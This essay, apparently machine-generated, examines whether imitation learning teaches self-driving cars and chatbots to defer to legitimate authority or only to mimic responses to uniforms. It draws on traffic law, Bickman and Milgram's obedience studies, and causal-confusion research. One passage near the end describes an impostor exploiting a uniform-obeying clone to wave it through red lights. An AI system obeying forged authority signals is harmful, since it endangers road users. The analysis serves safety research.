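# Learning to follow social authority signals from imitating human responses

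## What authority signals are and what it means to follow them well

A driver with a green light must still stop if a police officer at the junction raises an arm, because road law ranks the officer above the light. Under Article 5 of South Korea's *Road Traffic Act* (2021), for example, drivers and pedestrians must obey lights and signs unless a police officer or police assistant directing traffic tells them otherwise. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty concluded in Vienna, commits its member states to bring their own rules into line with it. Under the convention, signs and lights override the general traffic rules, lights override the signs that regulate priority, and an authorized official directing traffic overrides all of them.

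Most people can do this without having read either text. A machine that shares the road needs the same ability. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that human drivers know how to react to an officer's gestures, while a self-driving vehicle has to be taught. One way to teach it is to record people as they respond to officers, signs and lights, and to train a model to respond as they do. It is an open question whether a model trained this way learns to obey the people who are entitled to give orders or only to react to raised arms and reflective vests.

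An authority signal here means a gesture, sign, light, uniform or form of words by which someone entitled to direct others tells them what to do. Examples include a raised arm, a road-closure sign, the flashing lights of a school bus and a written instruction from the company that runs a chatbot. A camera can't detect whether someone is entitled to give directions. John Searle's *Social Ontology* (2006) explains why by comparing a knife with a banknote. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, whereas a twenty-dollar bill buys things because people collectively accept it as money. The bill's physical form hardly matters so long as people can easily recognize it and can't easily counterfeit it. A police officer's power to stop traffic likewise comes from law and general acceptance. The uniform is only evidence of that power and, like a banknote, can be copied.

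### Learning by copying

A demonstration is a recorded example of what a person saw and did. Imitation learning is the family of methods that train a machine on demonstrations. The simplest is behavioral cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a model to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for learning from demonstrations, which is that showing a task can be easier, more efficient or safer than programming it, writing down a numerical reward that captures it, or letting a robot learn it by trial and error. Deference to traffic officers looks like a good candidate for this approach, because people often drive past waving strangers but few could write out all the conditions under which they would do so.

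The training objective fits on one line:

$$\hat{\pi}=\underset{\pi\in\Pi}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i\mid o_i)$$

Here $i$ numbers the $N$ recorded moments. The observation $o_i$ is the recorded information about the scene at moment $i$, such as camera images, and $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took then. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action, given an observation, so $\pi(a_i\mid o_i)$ is the probability it gives to the demonstrator's action. $\Pi$ is the set of all policies the model can represent, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Training searches that set for the policy with the highest sum, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy it finds. The logarithm heavily penalizes a policy that gives the demonstrator's action a very low probability. A probability of one half lowers the sum by about 0.7, while a probability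 of one in a hundred lowers it by about 4.6.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the same objective as a loss to minimize and point out that it is also the basis of language models that produce text one piece at a time. For these models, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece. The same formula therefore covers both self-driving cars and chatbots that learn by imitating people.

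Suppose the data hold 100 moments that look the same to the camera, with a green light and an officer's arm in the air. The driver stopped in 97 of them and went on in three. If the policy gives stopping a probability $p$, these moments contribute $97\log p+3\log(1-p)$ to the sum. This is largest at $p=0.97$, so the trained policy will stop as often as the demonstrators did. The three who went on may have been too close to stop safely, or they may have been looking at their phones. The formula cannot separate those cases unless the recording does, and it has no term for why anybody stopped. Gammelli and colleagues say one of the central difficulties of imitation is working out which parts of a demonstration the learner should copy, since much of the detail is irrelevant to the task. A clone can even learn to respond to something that merely accompanied the braking.

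### Four questions about any order

To follow an authority signal well, an agent has to get four things right, and road law has something definite on each.

1. What does the signal mean, and for whom?
2. Is its sender entitled to give it?
3. How far does the order reach, and how long does it hold?
4. What should the agent do when the order conflicts with another rule or with safety?

The meaning of a traffic officer's hand signal depends on where the viewer is. Wiederer and colleagues note that a motionless pose that means "stop" to drivers on one street can mean "go" to drivers on the street at right angles to it. Baek and Lee (2022), in *Traffic control hand signal recognition using convolution and recurrent neural networks*, used the sixteen gestures that Korean police learn at their academy. In each, the officer points an arm at the driver concerned, gives the command, and lowers the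 arm. Only five of the sixteen are for a driver directly in front of the officer, and a car in that position should not obey the other eleven. Hand signals like these also figured in a 2026 recall of self-driving taxis.

What a signal means and who is entitled to give it are separate questions, and a system can be good at answering one with no information about the other. The Korean Act lists who may direct traffic: police officers, the autonomous police of Jeju province, and assistants designated by presidential decree. It also lets the state provide uniforms and traffic-directing equipment to "exemplary drivers", volunteers with good driving records, so a person properly directing traffic in Korea need not look like a police officer. The Vienna treaty requires officials who direct traffic to be easy to identify at a distance, by night as well as by day. The classifier that Wiederer and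 colleagues built takes as input only a moving stick figure of 17 body joints. They count it as an advantage that the figure does not depend on the individual's appearance, because the classifier then works for any traffic controller, but this also means it works for anyone else who makes the same gestures. Five actors in motion-capture suits made the training gestures in a closed space, with colored markers for the waiting cars. Such recordings are a sensible way to learn what a gesture means, but they contain no information about who may make it.

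The law specifies in detail whom a signal binds and for how long. Under Article 6 of the *Convention on Road Traffic*, an upright arm means "stop" to all road users, but at an intersection it does not bind drivers who are already on it. Arms stretched out sideways stop traffic that would cut across their line, and the official may lower them afterwards, which implies that the order outlasts the gesture. An agent could correctly recognize that the arms had been lowered and still misunderstand the order by taking this as permission to go. The Korean *Road Traffic Act* also limits closures, allowing officers to close a road in an emergency such as a fire, but only temporarily and "within necessary limits".

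When a signal conflicts with other rules, the ranking already described mostly settles the matter: officer over light over priority sign. Conflicts with safety are harder to settle. The Convention excuses drivers who can no longer stop "with sufficient safety" from obeying the raised arm, but it also places officials' instructions above traffic regulations in general, and the duty to avoid endangering people is one of those regulations. Read literally, it would require a driver to obey an officer who waved the car into a pedestrian. That reading is hard to accept, and political philosophy helps explain what is wrong with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, last revised October 2025), most theorists hold that a legitimate order gives its subjects a reason to act that depends on its source and not on its content. Many add that the order replaces the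 subject's own weighing of the pros and cons, but only within a certain scope. In the entry's example, a manager can settle what employees do at work, even when another task would be more efficient, but that authority may not cover a task that is dangerous or immoral. On this view, an officer's wave overrides the light and the driver's own opinion about the best route, but not the duty to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

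### Deference and mimicry

Appropriate deference means obeying a signal because its sender is entitled to give it, for as long and as far as the order holds. Mimicry means reproducing the usual human reaction to a signal's appearance, whoever sent it. Despite the "because" in the first definition, a test for deference doesn't have to check a machine's motives, which would be hard to do. Behavior is enough, provided the tester looks at how it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that a state is rightly satisfied if people conform to its directives, whatever their motives.

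The test has two halves. In the first, the tester keeps the appearance and changes the entitlement. A passer-by who found the vest on a fence wears it and makes the same arm movements, and the scene holds some evidence of this, such as friends filming from the pavement and no police vehicle or roadworks nearby. In the second, the tester keeps the legitimate order and changes the appearance. The officer wears a rain cape, or the person directing traffic is a Korean volunteer in a uniform absent from the training data. An agent with appropriate deference changes its action in the first half and keeps it in the second. A mimic does the reverse, obeying impostors and ignoring real officers who look unusual.

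Two cautions apply to the first half. First, if the forgery is so good that the agent's input is identical, no agent, human or machine, can act differently, and the failure reflects the sensors rather than the policy. Second, the agent should sometimes obey a fake signal. A person standing in the road with an arm up is a reason to stop even if the person is a prankster, and stopping delays the agent by only a few seconds. Orders that would be dangerous to follow if they were fake, such as a wave through a red light, are more revealing.

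In ordinary use, the two kinds of agent can behave identically. Nearly everyone who stands in a junction in police uniform and raises an arm is a police officer, so "stop for people entitled to stop me" and "stop for people in that uniform" recommend the same action at every recorded moment. Both rules therefore give the same probabilities to the same actions and get the same sum in the cloning formula, so training doesn't favor either. More data of the same kind won't change this, because every new example adds equally to both sums. Some laws are meant to keep appearance and entitlement together. Article 4 of the Convention, for example, requires states that have not joined the companion treaty on road signs to prohibit any board, notice or device that road users might confuse with a real sign. A forged signal is a readable authority signal shown by someone not entitled to give it. When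 one appears, the two rules recommend different actions, so it matters which one the machine has learned. The rarity of forgeries in the training data is little comfort, because a forger chooses when and where to appear.

### Two answers

One reason to expect cloning to work is that human conduct already reflects the distinctions that matter. People do not stop for a man hailing a friend across the street, or wait forever at a closure sign that a crew has plainly left behind. A model that predicts their actions accurately has to respond to whatever they respond to. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), which clones human operators steering a robot among pedestrians, describes the aims of the task as "encoded implicitly" in the demonstrated behavior. There is also theoretical support. Foster and colleagues prove that if the set $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's own policy,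 the clone's behavior over whole sequences of actions converges on the demonstrator's, with an error bound that halves each time the number of demonstrations doubles. They do not assume that the demonstrator is optimal. So if drivers are discerning about who may direct them, and the recordings contain the cues they use, a good enough clone will be discerning too.

Sceptics reply that this guarantee applies only to situations like those in the recordings, and that ordinary recordings lack forged signals. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation methods, warns that a cloned policy may "hallucinate" actions in states that the demonstrations do not represent. Gammelli and colleagues add that small errors accumulate as the machine acts and carry it further into such states. The recordings may also lack the cues that people responded to. A driver who ignores a man in a vest may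 have seen him take it out of a bag a minute earlier, or heard on the radio that the road was open, but the camera recorded neither.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes behavioral cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations show the correct action. This is a mild assumption for steering around a bend, but for deference it means assuming that people obey those with legitimate authority rather than anyone in a uniform. If they don't, a model that imitates them perfectly will learn the same mistake.

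## How people respond to uniforms and titles

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how discerning people are about authority, usually by dressing up an assistant and counting the strangers who go along with him. Because the assistants have no real authority, the experiments also show how people respond to fake signals of authority.

### Guards, milkmen and firefighters

*The Social Power of a Uniform* (Bickman, 1974) reports the best known of these experiments. Men dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped pedestrians in Brooklyn and told them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. According to Bonsor's *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, the sample was 153 adults, who each saw one outfit and received one request. The guard's outfit looked like a police uniform, with a badge and insignia but no gun.

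Pedestrians complied more with the guard than with the other two, but later accounts differ on how much more. Vaia's study guide, *Bickman Obedience Study*, gives 82% for the guard and 36% for the civilian for the bag, 89% and 33% for the dime, and 56% and 20% for the bus stop. Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020) gives 38% for the guard, 19% for the civilian and 14% for the milkman across all the requests. The guard can't have averaged 38% if his lowest rate was 56%, so one account is wrong or the two count compliance differently. In both accounts, the guard got at least twice the compliance that the civilian did. The individual percentages deserve little weight, since 153 people spread over nine combinations of outfit and request is only about 17 for each.

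The men in Bickman's experiment had no right to give anyone orders, and two of their requests would have been improper even from a real guard. A guard can't require a passer-by to give a stranger money. At the bus stop, the man cited a new law and pointed to a "No standing" sign that applied to bus drivers. Pedestrians who moved were wrong about both whom the sign applied to and who had the right to enforce it.

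The pedestrians had some reason to comply. A uniform is decent evidence that someone holds an office, they had seconds to decide, and they lost almost nothing by complying. Anyone who treats clothing as evidence will comply more with a guard than with a civilian, and most of the time this works well. Giving the dime is harder to excuse, because it would not have been a real guard's business.

Bickman also tested whether people complied because the guard was watching. In a second experiment, with 48 adults, the man either stayed nearby after asking for the dime or walked away, and this made no difference to compliance. Bickman inferred that the guard's power most likely rested on legitimacy, but when he gave questionnaires to college students, they did not rate the guard as more legitimate or more powerful than the milkman or the civilian. Bonsor adds that another group of students predicted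 less obedience to the guard than he got. People seem to be bad at judging how readily they defer, so a model trained on what they say they would do might respond to authority differently from one trained on recordings of what they did.

The psychologist Brad Bushman later tested the dime request with other clothes. The NZ Herald reports that in his first version, with 150 pedestrians, 82% gave money when the man was dressed as a firefighter, 50% when he wore a business suit and 45% when he was dressed as a "bum". In 1988 Bushman repeated the test with a woman giving the orders. The blog Behaviour Change (2014) reports compliance of 72% when she looked like she had an official role, 48% when she was formally dressed and 52% when she was scruffy. Firefighters have no special authority over parking meters, but the uniform raised compliance both times, while smart clothes alone made little difference.

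Many of the people who obeyed the firefighter told Bushman they did it because he told them to, while those who obeyed the man dressed in a suit or as a bum more often said it was the right thing to do. Philosophers expect people under a legitimate authority to obey because of who gave the order, but the man in the firefighter's uniform had no such authority over these pedestrians.

### Following a suit across the road

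People seem more likely to follow someone's example when that person is smartly dressed. Lefkowitz, Blake and Mouton (1955) had a man cross a street against an automatic traffic signal and watched the other pedestrians. More of them crossed against the signal when he did than when he obeyed it or was absent, and more still when he dressed as someone of high status. Gueguen and Pichot, in *The Influence of Status on Pedestrians' Failure to Observe a Road-Safety Rule*, mention a suit, a tie and a hat. According to O'Reilly's *Clothes Do Make You*, three and a half times as many people followed the man when he wore a suit as when he wore a work shirt and trousers.

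The well-dressed man who crossed against the red light gave no order, and a suit gives its wearer no right to direct anyone, so this is not an authority signal in the sense used here. It still matters for imitation, because a recording of the crossing would show several people following him, and each would count as a demonstration of how to treat a red light. A clone trained on enough of these demonstrations would learn that a red light matters less when somebody in front ignores it, and even less when that person is wearing a suit.

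People break traffic rules less often when someone in uniform is present, even if that person says nothing. Sigelman and Sigelman (1976), in *Authority and Conformity*, watched 726 drivers at four intersections in Lubbock, Texas, where the law prohibited right turns on red. Drivers broke the rule significantly less often when a uniformed figure stood at the corner. Police1, a trade site for police officers, describes an experiment of this kind in which the uniform belonged to no local force and had no badge or weapons. Farrar (1984), in *To Violate or Not to Violate*, observed 2,219 pedestrians at a crosswalk and found that they violated the signal more when someone else did and less when a uniformed figure was present.

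The Lubbock result is probably the most awkward of these for a self-driving car. The ban on turning applied whether or not anyone stood at the corner, and the uniformed figure gave no instruction. If people drive like this in the training data, a model that predicts them well will treat the ban as somewhat optional when no one in uniform is in view.

### The experimenter in the gray coat

Someone might hand over a dime just to avoid an argument, but Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale used an order that people had strong reasons to refuse. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) told 40 men that they were helping with research on memory. Each man tested a "learner" in the next room on word pairs and had to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, going up one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an accomplice who pounded on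 the wall at 300 volts and then stopped answering. When a man hesitated, the experimenter worked through four prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts, while a class of Yale seniors had predicted, on average, that about 1% would.

The experimenter in Milgram's study was a high school biology teacher in a gray technician's coat, with no power to punish anyone who refused. He claimed a role, which is all a user can do in a message to a language model. But Yale backed the research, so he had some right to run the session, though none to make one man keep hurting another who wanted to stop. The main problem was that his order exceeded his authority, and Milgram thought participants had only a vague idea of where a psychologist's powers ended.

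Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, several of which changed who gave the directions or how they were given. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, confirmed the counts from his handwritten data sheets. In the versions below, participants could hear the learner's protests, whereas in the 1963 version they heard only the pounding.

| Who directed the shocks | Participants who reached 450 volts |
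|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter away, leaving recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter away, leaving a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Apparent fellow participant whom the experimenter had put in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Apparent fellow participant with no such authority | 4 of 20 |
| Two experimenters who disagreed | 4 of 20 |
| Nobody (participant free to choose each level) | 1 of 40 |

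The two versions in which a fellow participant proposes the shocks come closest to testing appropriate deference, because he looks equally ordinary in both and the only difference is whether the experimenter has delegated authority to him. Obedience was 55% with that authority and 20% without it. With groups of 20, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so the result is only suggestive.

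Haslam and colleagues interpret the pair differently. The man without authority only suggested shock levels and left the participant to decide, and they think this explains the low figure better than his lack of standing does. When they analyzed 21 of the versions together, orders from a peer were associated with slightly more obedience after adjusting for other factors, although they warn that this finding may be unreliable. They conclude that psychologists may have overestimated the importance of legitimacy. They have a point about the wording, but the two explanations are hard to separate completely, because being put in charge is part of what turns a suggestion into an order.

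Disagreement between authorities had a clearer effect. When one experimenter told people to stop and the other told them to continue, most stopped. Scientific American reports that nobody reached 450 volts, whereas Haslam and colleagues count four of 20 who did. Their count uses the second part of the session because the first ended at 150 volts and did not give everyone the chance to defy the experimenter.

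Obedience fell from 25 of 40 to nine of 40 when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone instead of in the room, presumably because refusing is less awkward when nobody is standing there. The drop doesn't show good judgment, since the experimenter had the same authority in both cases and his order was just as wrong. Milgram (1974), in *Obedience to Authority*, lists politeness, the wish to keep a promise and the awkwardness of withdrawing among the things that kept people at the switches. Distance from the victim also mattered. Only 12 of 40 went to the end when they had to hold the learner's hand to a plate, but 37 of 40 did when they read out the words and someone else gave the shocks. All these influences are unrelated to whether the experimenter was entitled to give the order.

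### Doubts about Milgram's data

Some participants may not have believed in the shocks. Milgram maintained that nearly all did, and participants rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Haslam and colleagues point to signs of skepticism among many participants and to Milgram's notes, which suggest that some versions of the experiment were hard to take seriously. The sweating and trembling he recorded suggest that some participants believed in the shocks, but a fair number may still have seen through the trick. A clone would learn to press the switch from both doubters and believers, because their records look the same.

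Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods, so the published rates partly measure how people respond to persistent, improvised pressure. Researchers still disagree about why participants continued. Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of the 2014 analysis) and Stephen Reicher argue in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012) that participants were not conforming blindly. They suggest that people may do terrible things because they identify with an authority who presents those acts as virtuous.

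More recent experiments avoid the highest voltages for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication stopped at 150 volts, the point at which Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out, and most of his participants were still willing to continue. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) used the same limit, and 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed every switch up to it. These results make it unlikely that Milgram's findings were specific to the 1960s, but they don't show how many people today would go to 450 volts.

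FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that Burger and two colleagues later found that people complied less as the prods became more forceful. Some of this must be selection, since only people who have already resisted three prods hear the fourth. But a forceful order can also backfire. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes a medical technician he calls Gretchen Brandt, who balks at 210 volts. When the experimenter tells her she has no other choice, she answers, "I think we are here on our own free will", and refuses to go further. She denied that his authority reached that far, though she never questioned that he was an experimenter. A machine ought to pick up this kind of judgment.

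### Gullibility and judgment in the same data

Sceptics about cloning complain that ordinary recordings contain too few forged signals. Bickman's and Bushman's results suggest a worse problem, that adding more may not help. Suppose a company filmed thousands of encounters with fake guards and trained a model on how people responded. If most people obeyed, the cloning objective would reward the model for obeying too, and the better it fitted the data, the more easily an impostor could direct it. Recordings of impostors are useful only if the people in them refused to obey, or if someone has corrected the labels.

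The same experiments also give some support to the optimists, because people did not obey everyone equally. They mostly held back when two authorities contradicted each other or when nobody had ordered them to go on, and perhaps when the man giving directions had no standing. A model trained on enough of this behavior could learn to treat these circumstances as reasons for caution, if the recordings included them. A dashboard camera would film two officers waving in opposite directions, but it would be less likely to record one of them telling a bystander to take over.

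Imitation gives a clone no way to separate the human sensitivities worth copying from the rest. In another version of Milgram's experiment, two apparent fellow participants refused to continue, and only four of the 40 real participants went to the end. The same tendency to follow others that helped these people resist a bad order also helped pedestrians in the 1955 study ignore a valid signal. Judging that the first group was right requires already knowing which instruction was valid.

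## A cloned driver that brakes because the brake light is on

A clone may not even copy people's gullibility correctly, because it can match the recorded actions almost perfectly while responding to something the people ignored. The standard example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A sees the windshield and the dashboard, while model B sees the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only model B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake when the light is on.

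This failure is usually called causal confusion, in which a cloned policy relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it.

### Why the mistake stays hidden

The brake light can look like a very good predictor of braking. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and in one minute of driving the driver brakes once, for five seconds, to let a pedestrian cross. The light lags slightly behind the pedal, so it is off in the first of the 50 braking frames and still on in the first frame after the driver lets go. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on gets two frames wrong out of 600, an accuracy of 99.7%. Testing the policy on recordings left out of the training, which is the usual check, wouldn't expose the mistake, because the light and the pedal go together in those recordings too.

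One of the two wrong frames is the one in which the driver decided to brake. Once the clone is in control, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car keeps moving toward the pedestrian. If the clone does brake for some other reason, the light comes on and the clone keeps braking. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) discusses a failure of this second kind, the "inertia problem", in which a cloned car that has stopped, for instance at a traffic light, often stays there.

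De Haan and colleagues describe the problem in the notation of causal inference. Predicting recorded actions requires only $p(A\mid X)$, the probability of action $A$ given that the scene looks like $X$. But driving requires $p(A\mid do(X))$, the probability that the driver would choose $A$ if someone set the scene to $X$ from outside. For braking and a lit brake light, the first probability is close to one. The second is no higher than it would be with the light off, because drivers don't brake in response to their own dashboards. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that gets the second probability right for every scene must also have identified which features cause the expert's actions.

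This explains why model A did worse with more information. The dashboard showed what the driver had just done, which predicts very well what the driver will do a tenth of a second later. Memory, a speedometer reading or a record of the car's recent positions can cause the same problem.

### Games and simulated streets

De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs that had learned the tasks by trial and error. One clone saw only the ordinary observations, while another also saw the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a digit in the corner of the screen. The clones with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it.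 In Pong, the clone with the extra information played worse even though it predicted held-out actions more accurately.

They also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and others, who trained two policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one policy received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
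| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The spread in the collision counts was almost as large as their averages, so that row is weak evidence by itself. But all three driving measures point in the same direction, opposite to the prediction score.

Causal confusion is still a problem. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving model that plans a path from camera images and the car's speed by feeding it a speed of zero while the car was moving. The average gap between the model's planned path and the human driver's rose from 0.74 to 6.94 meters. The paper's own version, trained to discount misleading context, had smaller errors, but its gap also grew about ninefold, from 0.54 to 4.80 meters. Some reliance on speed is reasonable, since a car's speed affects where it will be in three seconds, so the test shows that the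 models rely heavily on speed but not how much of that reliance is a mistake.

Asking a model to reason in words doesn't clearly help either. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text or actions, to watch a video of an accident, explain what would have prevented it, and then choose to stop, slow down or keep going. The explanations mostly made the models more cautious. One model's success rate rose from 22% to 46% on scenes that called for stopping, but fell from 59% to 45% on scenes that called for keeping going. When Oh and Lee hid the object that had caused the accident, the models changed their decisions about as often as when an irrelevant object was hidden, whereas people changed theirs only when the cause was hidden.

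### Finding the cause by experiment

De Haan and colleagues' remedy has two stages. They first describe each scene by $n$ separate factors, such as the position of the ball in Pong. Any factor may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are $2^n$ candidate causal graphs. With the 30 factors they used for Pong, that is more than a billion. Training a separate policy for each would be hopeless, so they train one network to stand in for all of them:

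$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\,G])$$

Here $G$ is a list with a one or a zero for each factor, and $X\odot G$ is the scene with the factors marked zero blanked out. The network $f_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, receives the masked scene and the mask $G$. During training $G$ changes at random, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset of the factors.

The second stage identifies the right mask in one of two ways. One is to let the policies drive and score each complete run to see which masks work. To avoid trying a billion masks, de Haan and colleagues assume that each factor adds to or subtracts from the score independently, and fit those contributions by linear regression. The other is to collect the situations where the masked policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do in them.

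Running the policies nearly closed the gap on MountainCar and Hopper after tens of runs and identified the true causes. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit. Expert queries also helped on MountainCar and Hopper but failed on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is probably because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring well.

Finding the causes by statistics alone would avoid the need for experiments, but the standard test failed in MountainCar. The test checks whether a factor still helps to predict the action once the previous scene and action are known. In MountainCar, the past almost completely determines the present, so the two real causes provided only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of further information about the action, and the irrelevant factor provided 0.027. The test would have classified none of the three as a cause.

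The method has been shown to work only in fairly simple synthetic settings, and it needs input that is already separated into factors. It did worse on MountainCar when de Haan and colleagues mixed the factors together. A street scene is not already separated this way, and the same few numbers may encode a vest, an arm and a patrol car together.

### When the uniform really is the cause

Causal confusion in the strict sense could easily affect deference. Most drivers who stop for an officer are probably behind another car that has already stopped. A clone could learn to stop for the brake lights ahead without learning about the officer, and nobody would notice until the clone was first in the queue. De Haan and colleagues' remedy suits this case because the officer caused the drivers to stop, and an experiment could show that.

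Uniforms differ from the brake light because they do influence whether drivers stop. If an experimenter randomly chose who wore a uniform, drivers would stop more often for the people wearing one, much as pedestrians more often obeyed Bickman's fake guard. A method that recovered the true causes of human behavior would therefore keep the uniform as a cause, and the resulting clone would still obey impostors.

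An example with invented numbers shows how the training data favor this. Drivers receive 1,000,000 signals from people in uniform. Of these, 999,900 come from real officers, and drivers obey them all. The other 100 come from impostors, and drivers obey 80 of those. We can compare two rules by how often each disagrees with what the drivers did.

| Rule | Disagreements if drivers obey 80 impostors | Disagreements if drivers obey 20 impostors |
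|---|---|---|
| Obey anyone in uniform | 20 | 80 |
| Obey only real officers | 80 | 20 |

If the drivers are gullible, cloning favors the first rule, which correctly predicts what they do 99.998% of the time. If they had spotted 80 of the impostors, the second rule would predict better, but only by 60 cases in a million. Predicting something else slightly better, such as how people react to a half-raised arm, could easily affect the training more than that difference.

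A neural network can learn policies other than these two rules. If it can tell impostors from officers, the best policy under the cloning formula is to obey officers every time and impostors 80% of the time, as the drivers did. This raises the sum of log probabilities to about −50, from about −236 for a policy that treats all uniforms alike. Over a million signals, the gain is less than 0.0002 per signal, so the formula favors learning the difference only very slightly.

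A forger can send false signals more often than one time in 10,000. Somebody who discovers that the car obeys uniforms can buy one and wave the car through a red light every day, at the junction of his choice. The rule's 99.998% score doesn't measure how it performs in his cases, and it gets all of them wrong. Copying discerning drivers would help but would not solve the problem, because the 20 impostors who still fooled them probably had the best costumes, and the attacker needs to copy only one of those costumes.

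### What the driver heard on the radio

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject the causal diagnosis of the brake-light case. They point out that de Haan and colleagues' experiments hid nothing from the learner, since the previous action was in the data. If the learner observes everything, has unlimited data and sees every kind of situation, cloning recovers the expert's policy. In their view, the failures come from too little data or too simple a model, and feedback makes them worse because each mistake changes what the clone sees next. They also found that plain cloning did very well on several popular benchmarks, which they took as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy.

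They concede that a cause missing from the recordings would cause problems even with unlimited data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the brake-light case as an example of this, with a road hazard as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. Either account could be right, depending on whether the camera recorded the hazard.

Hidden causes are likely to be common with authority signals. For example, three in ten drivers might pass a "road closed" sign, all because they heard on the radio that the road had reopened. A clone that can't hear the radio will also pass the sign 30% of the time, but whether or not the road has reopened, so it will sometimes enter a road that is still closed.

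Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example in which perfect imitation does no better than choosing actions at random. A drone films a highway and records the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. In their simplified version, every variable is zero or one, and the right action depends on both the traffic and the light. The driver always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. In the drone's data, the driver chooses each action half the time, whatever the traffic. A clone that copies those proportions exactly earns 0.5 on average.

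They also work out when imitation can succeed. If the learner sees everything that the expert used, cloning is valid. Otherwise, the causal graph alone can guarantee the expert's performance if and only if the learner can observe some set of variables that accounts for every link between the action and the outcome, other than the effect of the action itself. They call this condition the π-backdoor criterion. The learner can meet it without seeing information that influenced the driver but has no bearing on whether the action was right, such as a song that put the driver in a cautious mood, or information that it can work out from other things it sees.

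Car horns are an example of the second kind. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), a driver reacts to horns that a car without microphones can't hear. If side cameras show the surrounding cars that cause the honking, the clone can infer the horn and match the driver. Without those cameras, the clone is back to 0.5. A radio report about a closure is harder to infer this way, though steady traffic coming out of the "closed" road would be a decent clue.

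Sometimes the missing information matters only in certain conditions. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) consider a clone that can't see the speed limit. In light traffic it will average over roads with different limits and may crash on a winding one. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect what the human does, so the clone can copy safely. Likewise, a clone stuck behind a line of stopped cars doesn't need to know whether the officer at the front is genuine. In general, deciding whether imitation is possible under such conditions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

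Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate hidden influences that the expert knows about from those that nobody knows about. In their example, an airline's pricing experts know about seasonal demand, which the dataset omits, while unpredictable operating costs also push the recorded prices up and down. They write the recorded action as

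$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t^o)+u_t^\varepsilon$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded situation at time $t$, $u_t^o$ is what only the expert knows, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $u_t^\varepsilon$ is noise that nobody foresaw. For a driver, the radio report belongs in $u_t^o$, and a gust of wind that pushes the car sideways belongs in $u_t^\varepsilon$.

Their method assumes that the noise adds to the action and fades within a known number of steps. Records from before then don't contain the current noise but still help to predict the current situation, so the method uses them to average the noise out. It also uses the history to give the clone hints about the expert's private knowledge. In tests on ticket pricing and three simulated robots, the method came closest to the expert, while plain cloning did little better than acting at random. When the noise in the ticket-pricing test took 20 steps to fade,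 the hints were so old that the method did about as well as one that ignored private knowledge.

The assumptions suit a ticket price or a steering angle better than a decision to obey. Even when they hold, the method is meant to learn the expert's average action given the history. For a choice between stopping and passing, this average is a probability, so the result is again a clone that sometimes passes closure signs for no reason.

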